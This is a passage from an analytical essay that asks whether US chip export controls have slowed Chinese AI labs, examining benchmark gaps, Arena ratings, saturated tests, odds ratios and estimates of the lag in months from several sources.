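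Neither result helps distinguish B from C, because each result is equally likely under both. The distinction matters because C, like the failure reading, means the controls make little difference. Someone who takes a held-out lag as proof that the controls work has ruled out C without evidence.

Even the doubt that the tests cast on parity is little evidence about whether the controls matter. Hypothesis A includes the case in which China would have led without the controls. If that case makes up half of A, the probability that the controls matter is the probability of B plus half that of A. This total is 50% both before and after the tests, although the tests should change one's beliefs about the gap.

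Real held-out results can be stronger or weaker than this. *How far behind are open models?*, for instance, puts open models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. But a longer lag does not by itself favour B over C, which takes another kind of evidence. CSIS reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A founder short of chips is more likely to say this than one short of money. If the remark were twice as likely under B as under C, even odds would become two to one in favour of B.

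### Explaining awkward results

The claim that chip controls hold China back predicts a visible lag on benchmarks only if further assumptions hold, such as that the controls keep chips out, that Chinese labs can't keep up by copying, and that the American models on the leaderboard are the best that US labs have. When the lag fails to appear, a defender can drop one of these auxiliary assumptions, as philosophers of science call them, instead of the main claim, and that is often the right thing to do.

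A revision is legitimate when it has evidence beyond the result it explains and leads to new predictions that might fail. Adding an assumption also makes the overall claim less likely to be true. If a claim has a one-third chance of being true and now needs an unrelated assumption with a 30% chance, the probability that both are true is 10%.

#### Smuggled and stockpiled chips

Shortly after R1's release, Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to the reading that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. Some of these chips were still legal, some had probably shipped before a ban, and some seemed very likely to have been smuggled. A good model from a lab with that many chips was no surprise. Amodei added that the controls were meant to stop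 China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands, and that smugglers would find $100 billion of trade much harder to hide than $1 billion.

Most of this is reasonable. The chip count came from reporting on DeepSeek's hardware, not from R1's scores, and China could prove Amodei wrong by obtaining millions of chips. But Amodei also said that the mixture of chips showed the controls "actually working", since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only top-of-the-line H100s. CSIS cites conflicting evidence on how much the weaker chips mattered. There was almost no large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legal, because it was nearly as good as the H100, but Liang said Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same results. The mixture shows that the rules changed which chips DeepSeek bought, but not how much this hurt its models' performance.

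Amodei also argued that several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 because this kind of training was new and still cheap, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, released about 18 to 21 months later, are evidence against that prediction.

Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's accusation that Moonshot used banned chips to build K3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. The accusation deserves some suspicion because it came a week after an embarrassing result, but it named a type of chip and a country, so investigators can check it. If it is true, it supports the claim that chips matter and weakens the claim that the controls keep them from Chinese labs.

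#### Distillation

Distillation is harder to assess because nobody outside the labs knows how much it contributes. Amodei's defence of the controls didn't rely on it and took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value. scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. A lab that only follows a few months behind should improve at the same pace the leader did, but since August to October 2025 Chinese labs had improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones. The index is capped at 100, which might make the leaders' progress look slow, so scaling01 applied a transformation that stretches out the compressed scores. Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American labs.

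scaling01 does not think this is a particularly good way to date the start of distillation, and offers other explanations. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, the labs may have trained for the visible abilities that the index tests, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. Anyone who relies on distillation should therefore say what would count against it. It ought to help less when American companies restrict access to their models, for example, and it can't easily explain a Chinese model that does something no American model has done.

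#### Unreleased American models

scaling01 thought the likeliest explanation for K3's apparent catch-up was that American labs were holding back their best models. If Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already been out in July, "we wouldn't be talking about any type of catch-up". Both have since come out. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58. scaling01 doesn't trust that index as a measure of general ability, and K3.1 Pro is a newer model than K3, so this isn't a clean refutation. But people were certainly still talking about catch-up.

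There is independent evidence that labs hold models back. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as highly, 37 days before K3's launch. That delay of about three and a half months is as long as some estimates of the whole gap. The assumption becomes untestable, however, if its defenders answer every Chinese release by citing a better unreleased American model without saying how much better it is or when it will appear. A fair comparison would also have to allow for unreleased Chinese models.

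#### Efficiency

Some critics of the controls say Chinese labs learned to do more with fewer chips because chips were scarce. CSIS replies that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency, and that DeepSeek's parent company, the trading firm High-Flyer, was obsessed with it before the controls existed, though mainly to trade faster.

Amodei replied that DeepSeek V3, the model underlying R1, was no cheaper to train than the existing trend would predict. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the American models of a year earlier, a gap he equated to roughly a twofold difference in training cost. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much to train as those models and still been "totally normal". DeepSeek's reported cost for the final training run was about $5.6 million, and Amodei said that Claude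 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that is a little over five times V3's reported cost, which is within the trend.

This is a good use of an auxiliary assumption, because a ratio of 50 would have contradicted it. But the fourfold rate is Amodei's guess. In 2020, his team published a rate of 1.68-fold a year. He considers that figure out of date, and it leaves out some sources of savings. At the 2020 rate, ordinary progress would account for a ratio of only about 3.4, and V3 would look unusually cheap.

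Defenders and critics of the controls can both interpret any benchmark gap so that it doesn't count against their position. A defender might say that a small gap shows chips are reaching China despite the controls, and that a large one shows the controls are working. A critic might say that a small gap shows the controls have failed, and that a large one shows they are pushing China towards self-sufficiency, which will make them fail later.

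### Whether the trend is more informative

A critic can accept all of this and reply that the trend in the gap matters more than its size. If Chinese models have gained ground since Washington began restricting chips in 2022, the controls can't be doing much. AI Frontiers made a similar argument in July 2025. It acknowledged that the difference in chips might produce a larger gap in the next year or two, but said that three years of fairly even benchmark results suggested the opposite.

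This is the best objection to the counterfactual argument, because a trend removes the influence of anything that stays the same. A constant Chinese disadvantage in data, for example, would affect the size of the gap but not whether it narrows. But the change in G₁ equals the change in G₀ plus the change in the effect of the controls, so the trend isolates that effect only if G₀ would have stayed constant. Suppose the gap falls from nine months to four, but would have fallen from six to minus two without the controls. Their effect then grows from three months to six while the gap narrows. China's AI industry was growing quickly before 2022, so there is no particular reason to assume a constant G₀.

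The objection also holds only if the controls have had time to work. The 2022 rules let Nvidia sell A800s and H800s to China for another year. Its sales there exceeded $9 billion in that time, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI. High-Flyer had already acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's final run, which 10,000 H800s could have completed in under 12 days. A lab with a stockpile could therefore keep training models for some time after new sales stopped.

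But a stockpile loses value as leading labs use more compute. If their compute use grows 4.6-fold a year, the same chips are worth about a fifth as much, relative to the frontier, after one year and about a twentieth after two. Stockpiled chips are a good explanation for R1, which came 15 months after the US closed the H800 loophole, but a poor one for K3, which came 33 months after it, when the same stock would have been worth less than a sixtieth as much.

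A defender of the controls has to explain K3 by access to newer chips, and Chinese companies had legal ways to get it. Washington had loosened its rules on the H20 and H200, and the companies could use advanced chips remotely until the November rule. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes that rule as closing a loophole. Some of the narrowing happened while the controls were getting looser, as one would expect if chips matter.

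Defenders also say the controls will have more effect later. RAND wrote in May 2025 that they might "eventually bite harder" as clusters grow, because matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's. CSIS expected the most severe effects as compute grew tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold. At 4.6-fold growth a year, compute would have reached ten times its March 2025 level around September 2026 and would reach a hundred times that level around March 2028.

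So far the American lead has not clearly widened. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. Lambert found it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones given the difference in compute, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. This is evidence against the prediction that the lead would grow quickly. It is weaker evidence that the controls have had no effect, since chips have got past them and the rules have been loosened and tightened again.

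Even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted curves to two indexes. Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI has published an average lag of three months for open-weight models on the Epoch index, and its average since January 2026 is four months. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the time of R1, but R1 had the longest lag of the three models Raschka considered.

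A sudden change in the rules would be a better test than a slow trend, because other causes have less time to shift. The November rule is one such change. Rhodium reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities. If overseas chips were keeping Chinese labs close, their lag should grow during 2027 as models trained with less compute come out. If the cause is money or data, the lag should stay about the same. Comparing Chinese labs with a follower such as Amazon, which the rule does not cut off from chips, would help show whether the lag had grown only because the leaders sped up. Anthropic wants limits on the speed of frontier development as well as tighter controls, and if American labs slowed down under such limits in 2027, the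 gap might stay the same even though the rule was working.

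## Public leaderboards and saturated tests

Most claims that the gap has closed go back to a handful of public rankings. The best-known claim comes from an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* states that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its figures come from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026). Some news coverage drew a strategic conclusion from the change. Business Today wrote that US policymakers had once counted on the gap as a "strategic buffer".

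TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. In October its analyst Robert Lea lowered the figure to 3%. That figure comes from LiveBench, a public test made up of questions, puzzles and tasks, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. The same article relayed Bloomberg's remark that such progress was leading people to question whether American export limits work. Lea's quoted comments are narrower, doubting that the US could keep its technological lead for long and warning that rankings of this kind keep changing.

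Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. In late April, GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the index and the best Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, each scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 came third with 57, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the day after K3's launch. In October, the American lead over K3.1 Pro was three points, but that was on a newer version of the index and before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

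These gaps are on different scales, so a 3% gap on one is not directly comparable to a 3% gap on another, even though they all look small.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, gets answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes on them before the site reveals the models' names. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023, *Chatbot Arena*) launched the site with Elo ratings, the chess system in which each result moves both players' ratings. The site later switched to a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and finds the set of strengths that best predicts all the votes together. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe this method as logistic regression on the votes.

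On Arena's scale, the predicted chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Chinese models have become much more competitive on Arena since 2023. A 400-point lead on Arena means ten-to-one odds that voters will prefer the higher-rated model. With a 39-point lead, Claude Opus 4.6 would be chosen over Dola-Seed-2.0 about 56% of the time, if ties count as half a vote for each. The 300-point lead of May 2023 corresponds to at least 85%.

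Nearly all of that change had happened by February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1 and would have received 49% of the votes against it. Over the next 13 months, the American lead grew to 39 points. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the gap fluctuated during that time, but "effectively closed" is an odd description of a lead that was larger than a year earlier.

The percentage is harder to defend than the 39 points. Arena's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating would change the percentage without changing a single predicted vote. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same two models would have 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. The percentage also depends on which model's rating is the denominator. That seems to be the only reason Stanford HAI's chapter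 gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open one as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another.

The level of Arena's ratings also depends on how it treats ties. In a later table, the leading model, from Google, has a rating of 1,526 with ties included and 1,550 without them.

Chance error is a smaller problem here. Arena has collected millions of votes, and most of the leading models in the later table have a margin of error between three and six points, so a 39-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. Arena is less reliable at ranking models with similar scores. The top ten models in that table were all American and within 29 points of each other, and the tenth could have ranked anywhere from fourth to 21st. The best Chinese model was further down, at least 29 points behind the leader.

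The votes can also be biased in ways that more votes won't fix. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 the site began counting some votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these chats, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases. Stanford HAI warns that voters may also prefer longer answers or a particular style, whether or not the answers are correct. Critics argue that developers can tune their models to do well on the site.

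Even an unbiased 56% win rate could reflect very different gaps in ability. Suppose both models give a good answer to 80% of requests, so the vote on those is a coin toss, and the American model wins four times out of five on the other 20%. Its overall share is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56%. It would also get 56% if it were slightly better at everything. The follower reading predicts the first pattern, in which the leader is well ahead on the hard requests, but both patterns produce the same overall rating.

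### What a ceiling hides

Tests with right and wrong answers have a different problem. Near the maximum, large differences in ability turn into small differences in score.

Converting scores to odds makes the differences between models visible again. The odds of success are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, so a model that scores 80% has odds of four to one. The reason to use odds comes from item response theory (IRT), which estimates models' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the simplest form of IRT, the logarithm of the odds equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If two models attempt questions of the same difficulty, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability, however hard the questions are.

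CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks in April 2026. The table shows four of them, with odds ratios calculated from the scores. SMT 2025 is a mathematics contest, and PortBench is a held-out test in which models rewrite software in another programming language.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 3 | 4.1 |
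| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% | 6 | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 7 | 1.5 |
| PortBench | 44% | 78% | 34 | 4.5 |

In percentage points, DeepSeek was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on SMT 2025, a mathematics contest, and far behind on PortBench. The two gaps are about the same size when measured by the odds of a correct answer. DeepSeek got four times as many SMT 2025 questions wrong as GPT-5.5, but both models made so few errors that the difference in points was small. SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, has a wider gap than SMT 2025 in points but a much narrower one in odds.

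The comparison with PortBench is approximate, though the general point still holds. PortBench gives partial credit, so 78% is not strictly the share of tasks solved. The simple formula is also exact only when all questions are equally difficult, and real tests mix easy and hard ones.

Saturation also affects the trend. Suppose an American model's odds of answering a question correctly stay four times a Chinese model's while both improve. When the Chinese model scores 50%, the American one scores 80%. When the Chinese model reaches 80%, the American one has 94%, and at 96% it has 99%. The gap falls from 30 points to 14 and then to three, although the Chinese model has not caught up. Once both countries' models score above 50%, the gap on a fixed test will narrow unless the leader is pulling away.

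However, a ceiling probably doesn't explain Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. LiveBench's top score in October was 83.4, well short of the maximum. The 15% gap early in 2026 could have meant, for example, that the best American model scored 80 and the best Chinese one 68. If the odds ratio had then stayed the same, the Chinese model would have reached only about 73 by the time the American one reached 83.4. The gap would still have been about 13%, but it was actually 3%. Some parts of LiveBench may be closer to saturation than the average, but Chinese models do seem to have gained ground on that test.

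When models score near the maximum on a test, its designers usually write a harder one. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was a standard test for years. Its replacement, MMLU-Pro, has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. Stanford HAI notes that the same two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

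By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was also saturated, with the top 15 models scoring between 87.0% and 91.2%. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 89.3%, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 87.4%. Few people would conclude from this that o1 is the better model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also scored higher than GPT-5.2, at 87.8%, which is equally poor evidence that Alibaba had overtaken OpenAI.

### Why small differences near the top are unreliable

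Converting scores to odds can show a gap that a test's ceiling might obscure, but it also magnifies errors in the scores. CAISI rounds to whole percentages, so a reported 96% could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, and a reported 99% anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. Because of rounding alone, the odds ratio on SMT 2025 could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.4, compared with only 4.3 to 4.7 on PortBench.

Luck has a similar effect. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 96% and 99% mean four mistakes and one mistake. If two equally good models made five mistakes between them, each equally likely to come from either model, the split would be at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

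CAISI's other mathematics results show how unstable these ratios are. On PUMaC 2024, another contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, so the odds ratio is one. On OTIS-AIME-2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek 97%, so the ratio is infinite. The three contests test similar skills but give ratios of one, four and infinity. This suggests that they can't measure the difference between these models, so they don't establish that DeepSeek is four times worse at mathematics or that it is equally good.

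Errors in a test's answer key can also make a better model score lower than a worse one when both are near the maximum score. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 98%. A model can reach 99% only by matching some of the wrong answers, either by luck or because it has seen them before.

Nobody has a good figure for how common such questions are. Stanford HAI reports a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart with these numbers is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, reviewers confirmed 21 bad questions among the 50 GSM8K questions that a statistical method ranked as most likely to be faulty, and 42% is not the error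 rate for the whole test. Even so, a few dozen bad questions can outweigh a one-point lead when every leading model scores above 95%.

### The tests Moonshot chose for Kimi K3

The choice of tests can also produce a small gap. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3, and scaling01 tallied K3's results against each American rival.

| American model | Benchmarks on which K3 scored higher, out of 35 |
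|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 |

K3 was clearly ahead of Opus 4.8 on this list and behind Fable 5. Its 19 wins against GPT-5.6 Sol mean very little, because if each of the 35 benchmarks were a coin toss, K3 would win 19 or more about 37% of the time. A count of wins also doesn't show how large each one was.

Twelve of the benchmarks on the list test agents, 12 test understanding of images and video, eight test coding, and three test what Moonshot called reasoning and knowledge. A third of the list is therefore irrelevant to anyone who doesn't need a model that can read images. scaling01 found no tests of long documents, no dedicated tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or safety, and no serious mathematics beyond what a few general tests include. None of the tests measured how many tokens K3 needed to reach its answers.

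Moonshot's list omits at least one subject that would have made K3 look worse. In early results from Epoch AI, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

That doesn't make the list dishonest, since Moonshot published results showing that K3 lost to Fable 5 more often than not. Its coding tests also included two, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, that scaling01 considers informative because the tasks are large and take a long time. scaling01 concluded that K3 coded about as well as the American frontier models, but that the results did not show it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems right, because a developer naturally tests what it has been working on, and the subjects it leaves out are more likely to be its weak ones.

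Independent testers also have to choose which tests to include. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and the index did not account for each test's difficulty. Changing the tests between versions can also change scores substantially. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April. In July, Artificial Analysis described K3's score of 57 as a 13-point improvement on K2.6, which implies a revised score of 44 for K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 52 to 44 over the same months.

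The change in tests also widened the gap between models. In April, K2.6 was six points behind GPT-5.5. In July, Artificial Analysis described K3's score of 57 as comparable to GPT-5.5's. If "comparable" means within two points, K2.6 was by then at least 11 points behind GPT-5.5, so the apparent American lead over K2.6 had roughly doubled.

Rankings by vote also depend on the task. American models filled the top ten of Arena's later text ranking, but K3 led its ranking for building web pages in July, ahead of Fable 5.

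### Everyday usefulness

People who think the narrowing gaps show that export controls have failed can reply that these rankings measure what most people want from a model. Arena's voters submit their own requests. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index is a poor measure of general ability but says it "correlate[s] well with user experience" because it concentrates on economically useful tasks, and would describe it as an index of everyday usefulness.

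In September 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published results for 17 models on 21 coding tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts (92%), Kimi K3 and Fable 5 each succeeded in 57 (90%), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84%. The one-attempt difference between Fable 5.1 and K3 is well within chance, so a programmer with tasks like these has little reason to choose between them on quality.

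Developers seem to agree. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days, and GLM 5.3 Flash ranked third. In November, Arena (2026) labelled Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro a "daily driver", with near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price.

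Price explains part of this popularity. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) summarised an August Bloomberg analysis in which the top American systems were still more capable, but Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers by charging less. Not every strong Chinese model is especially cheap. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A developer who sends trillions of tokens to a cheap model has judged it good enough for the job, but not necessarily equal to the best.

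These results are bad news for anyone who wanted export controls to keep Chinese companies out of the ordinary AI market. They are much weaker evidence about whether the controls have delayed the hardest capabilities, because the follower reading also predicts that Chinese labs will match American ones on common, well-defined work. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, made a similar distinction in remarks quoted by China Daily, describing Chinese models as "broadly comparable" with their leading foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning and tool use.

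## Measuring the gap in months

A lag in months is easier to compare across indexes than a gap in points or percentages, because a month is always the same length. To convert benchmark scores into months, analysts have to work out when American models reached a Chinese model's current level. They can do this in several ways, which can give quite different answers from the same scores.

### From scores to dates

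Suppose one American model scores 50 on an index on 1 January and another scores 56 on 1 April. A Chinese model released on 1 July scores 52. No American model scored exactly 52, so the analyst has to choose which date to count from. Counting from the nearest weaker American model gives a lag of six months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one. Counting from the nearest stronger model gives three months, which is too short.

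Interpolation assumes that the American frontier rose steadily between the two releases. A score of 52 is a third of the way from 50 to 56, so the frontier would have passed it around 1 February, and the lag is five months.

Another approach is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the time between the two lines. If earlier Chinese models put the Chinese line at 50 on 1 July, the lag is six months, even though the newest model scored 52. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing, but concedes that it can hide a real break in the trend.

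*How far behind are open models?* measures the gap without a combined index, by comparing when open and closed models first crossed set scores on 17 separate benchmarks. One release can cross several of these thresholds at once, so the estimate depends on which earlier models it is matched with. In the comments, a reader worked out that DeepSeek V4 Pro would be five months behind if matched with models from November 2025, but eight to nine months behind if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro, which had crossed only the lower thresholds. The reply agreed, and added that some thresholds "may be judgement calls".

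### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Most published figures are backward-looking because both dates are already known, whereas a forward-looking figure is a forecast.

The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the follower is *D* points behind, the backward-looking lag is roughly *D* divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the forward-looking lag is roughly *D* divided by the follower's. For example, if the gap is eight points and the leader gains 16 points a year while the follower gains 12, the leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level.

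This also means the backward-looking lag can shrink while the gap in points stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. At double the speed, the leader covers the same number of points in half the time, so a 12-month lag becomes a six-month one. For the gap in points to stay constant, the follower must have sped up as well, so the shorter lag reflects faster progress in both countries rather than China catching up.

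Analysts can properly measure a forward-looking lag only after a follower has matched a particular model. Cloutier and colleagues judge that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5. GPT-4o had come out in May, so the lag for that level of ability was about seven months.

The measured lag also depends on the date the analyst chooses. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared in the following 29 days. If Raschka had counted from 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model, the lag at release would have been 52 days.

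Measuring the lag on the day the follower releases a model therefore gives its lowest value. If a lab releases a model every four months and is three months behind at each release, its lag grows to seven months just before the next release and averages five.

### Putting different tests on one scale

All of these methods need a scale that covers both old and new models, although no single test does. GPT-4 would fail almost every question on the hardest current benchmarks, and the newest models get nearly everything right on the ones that challenged GPT-4. Item response theory (IRT), the reason for comparing odds instead of percentage points, solves this problem too. Written as a chance of success instead of as odds, its simplest form is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

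P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both.

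#### CAISI's ratings

CAISI applies this simple form to individual tasks. The fit behind its lag estimate covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then scales the scores so that a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task, which is close to the scale of chess ratings.

In CAISI's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. GPT-5.5's chance is 58% where DeepSeek's is 10%, and 99% where DeepSeek's is 90%. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 16.

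GPT-5.5's odds on individual tests were mostly between 1.5 and 4.5 times DeepSeek's, which can be consistent with a ratio of 12.5 because those tests mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, and GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times as good on every task. DeepSeek then scores 50% overall and GPT-5.5 scores 79%, so the ratio of their overall odds is only 3.7.

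CAISI converts ratings to months by fitting a trend line to each country's frontier models. The American line leads the Chinese one by roughly eight months. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

#### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

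score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *α* is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. When the slope is steep, a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly saturated within a few model releases.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores and uses each model's best result across settings. It also corrects for known errors in the tests. For example, it rescales scores from the first version of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43% on its easier tiers.

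As with Arena's ratings, only the differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores to match. A model's score can also shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models, because it estimates all the scores together.

Raschka's figures come from a similar kind of scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes its Progress Index as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general capability. The company's Intelligence Index instead uses weights that people chose.

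### The main estimates

| Source | Period or date | Models that lag | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 months on average |
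| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Chinese and open-weight (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | American and open-weight (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

The first two rows use the same index and almost the same years, but one average is more than twice the other. One reason is that the open-weight group includes American models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was only 71 days behind on Raschka's measure. By contrast, according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That single delay is the maximum in Epoch's range.

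By 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the two groups overlapped heavily but were not identical. Alibaba's closed-weight Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index that spring, slightly above the 148.2 of the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

The difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight comes partly from the rules for deciding when a model has caught up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. To test significance, Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of the same scores. If the open-weight model came out ahead of an older frontier model in at least 5% of those trials, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the average lag rose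 from four months to six.

Epoch also reports an average gap of eight points, which it compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. So one could describe the same scores as a lag of four, six or more than eight months without an arithmetic error.

CAISI and Epoch may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5. Epoch's index put Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro, 1.6 points above the same American model.

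### Kimi K3, from six weeks to eleven months

scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways shortly after its launch on 16 July 2026.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest stronger and weaker American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Interpolation between them | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| National trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
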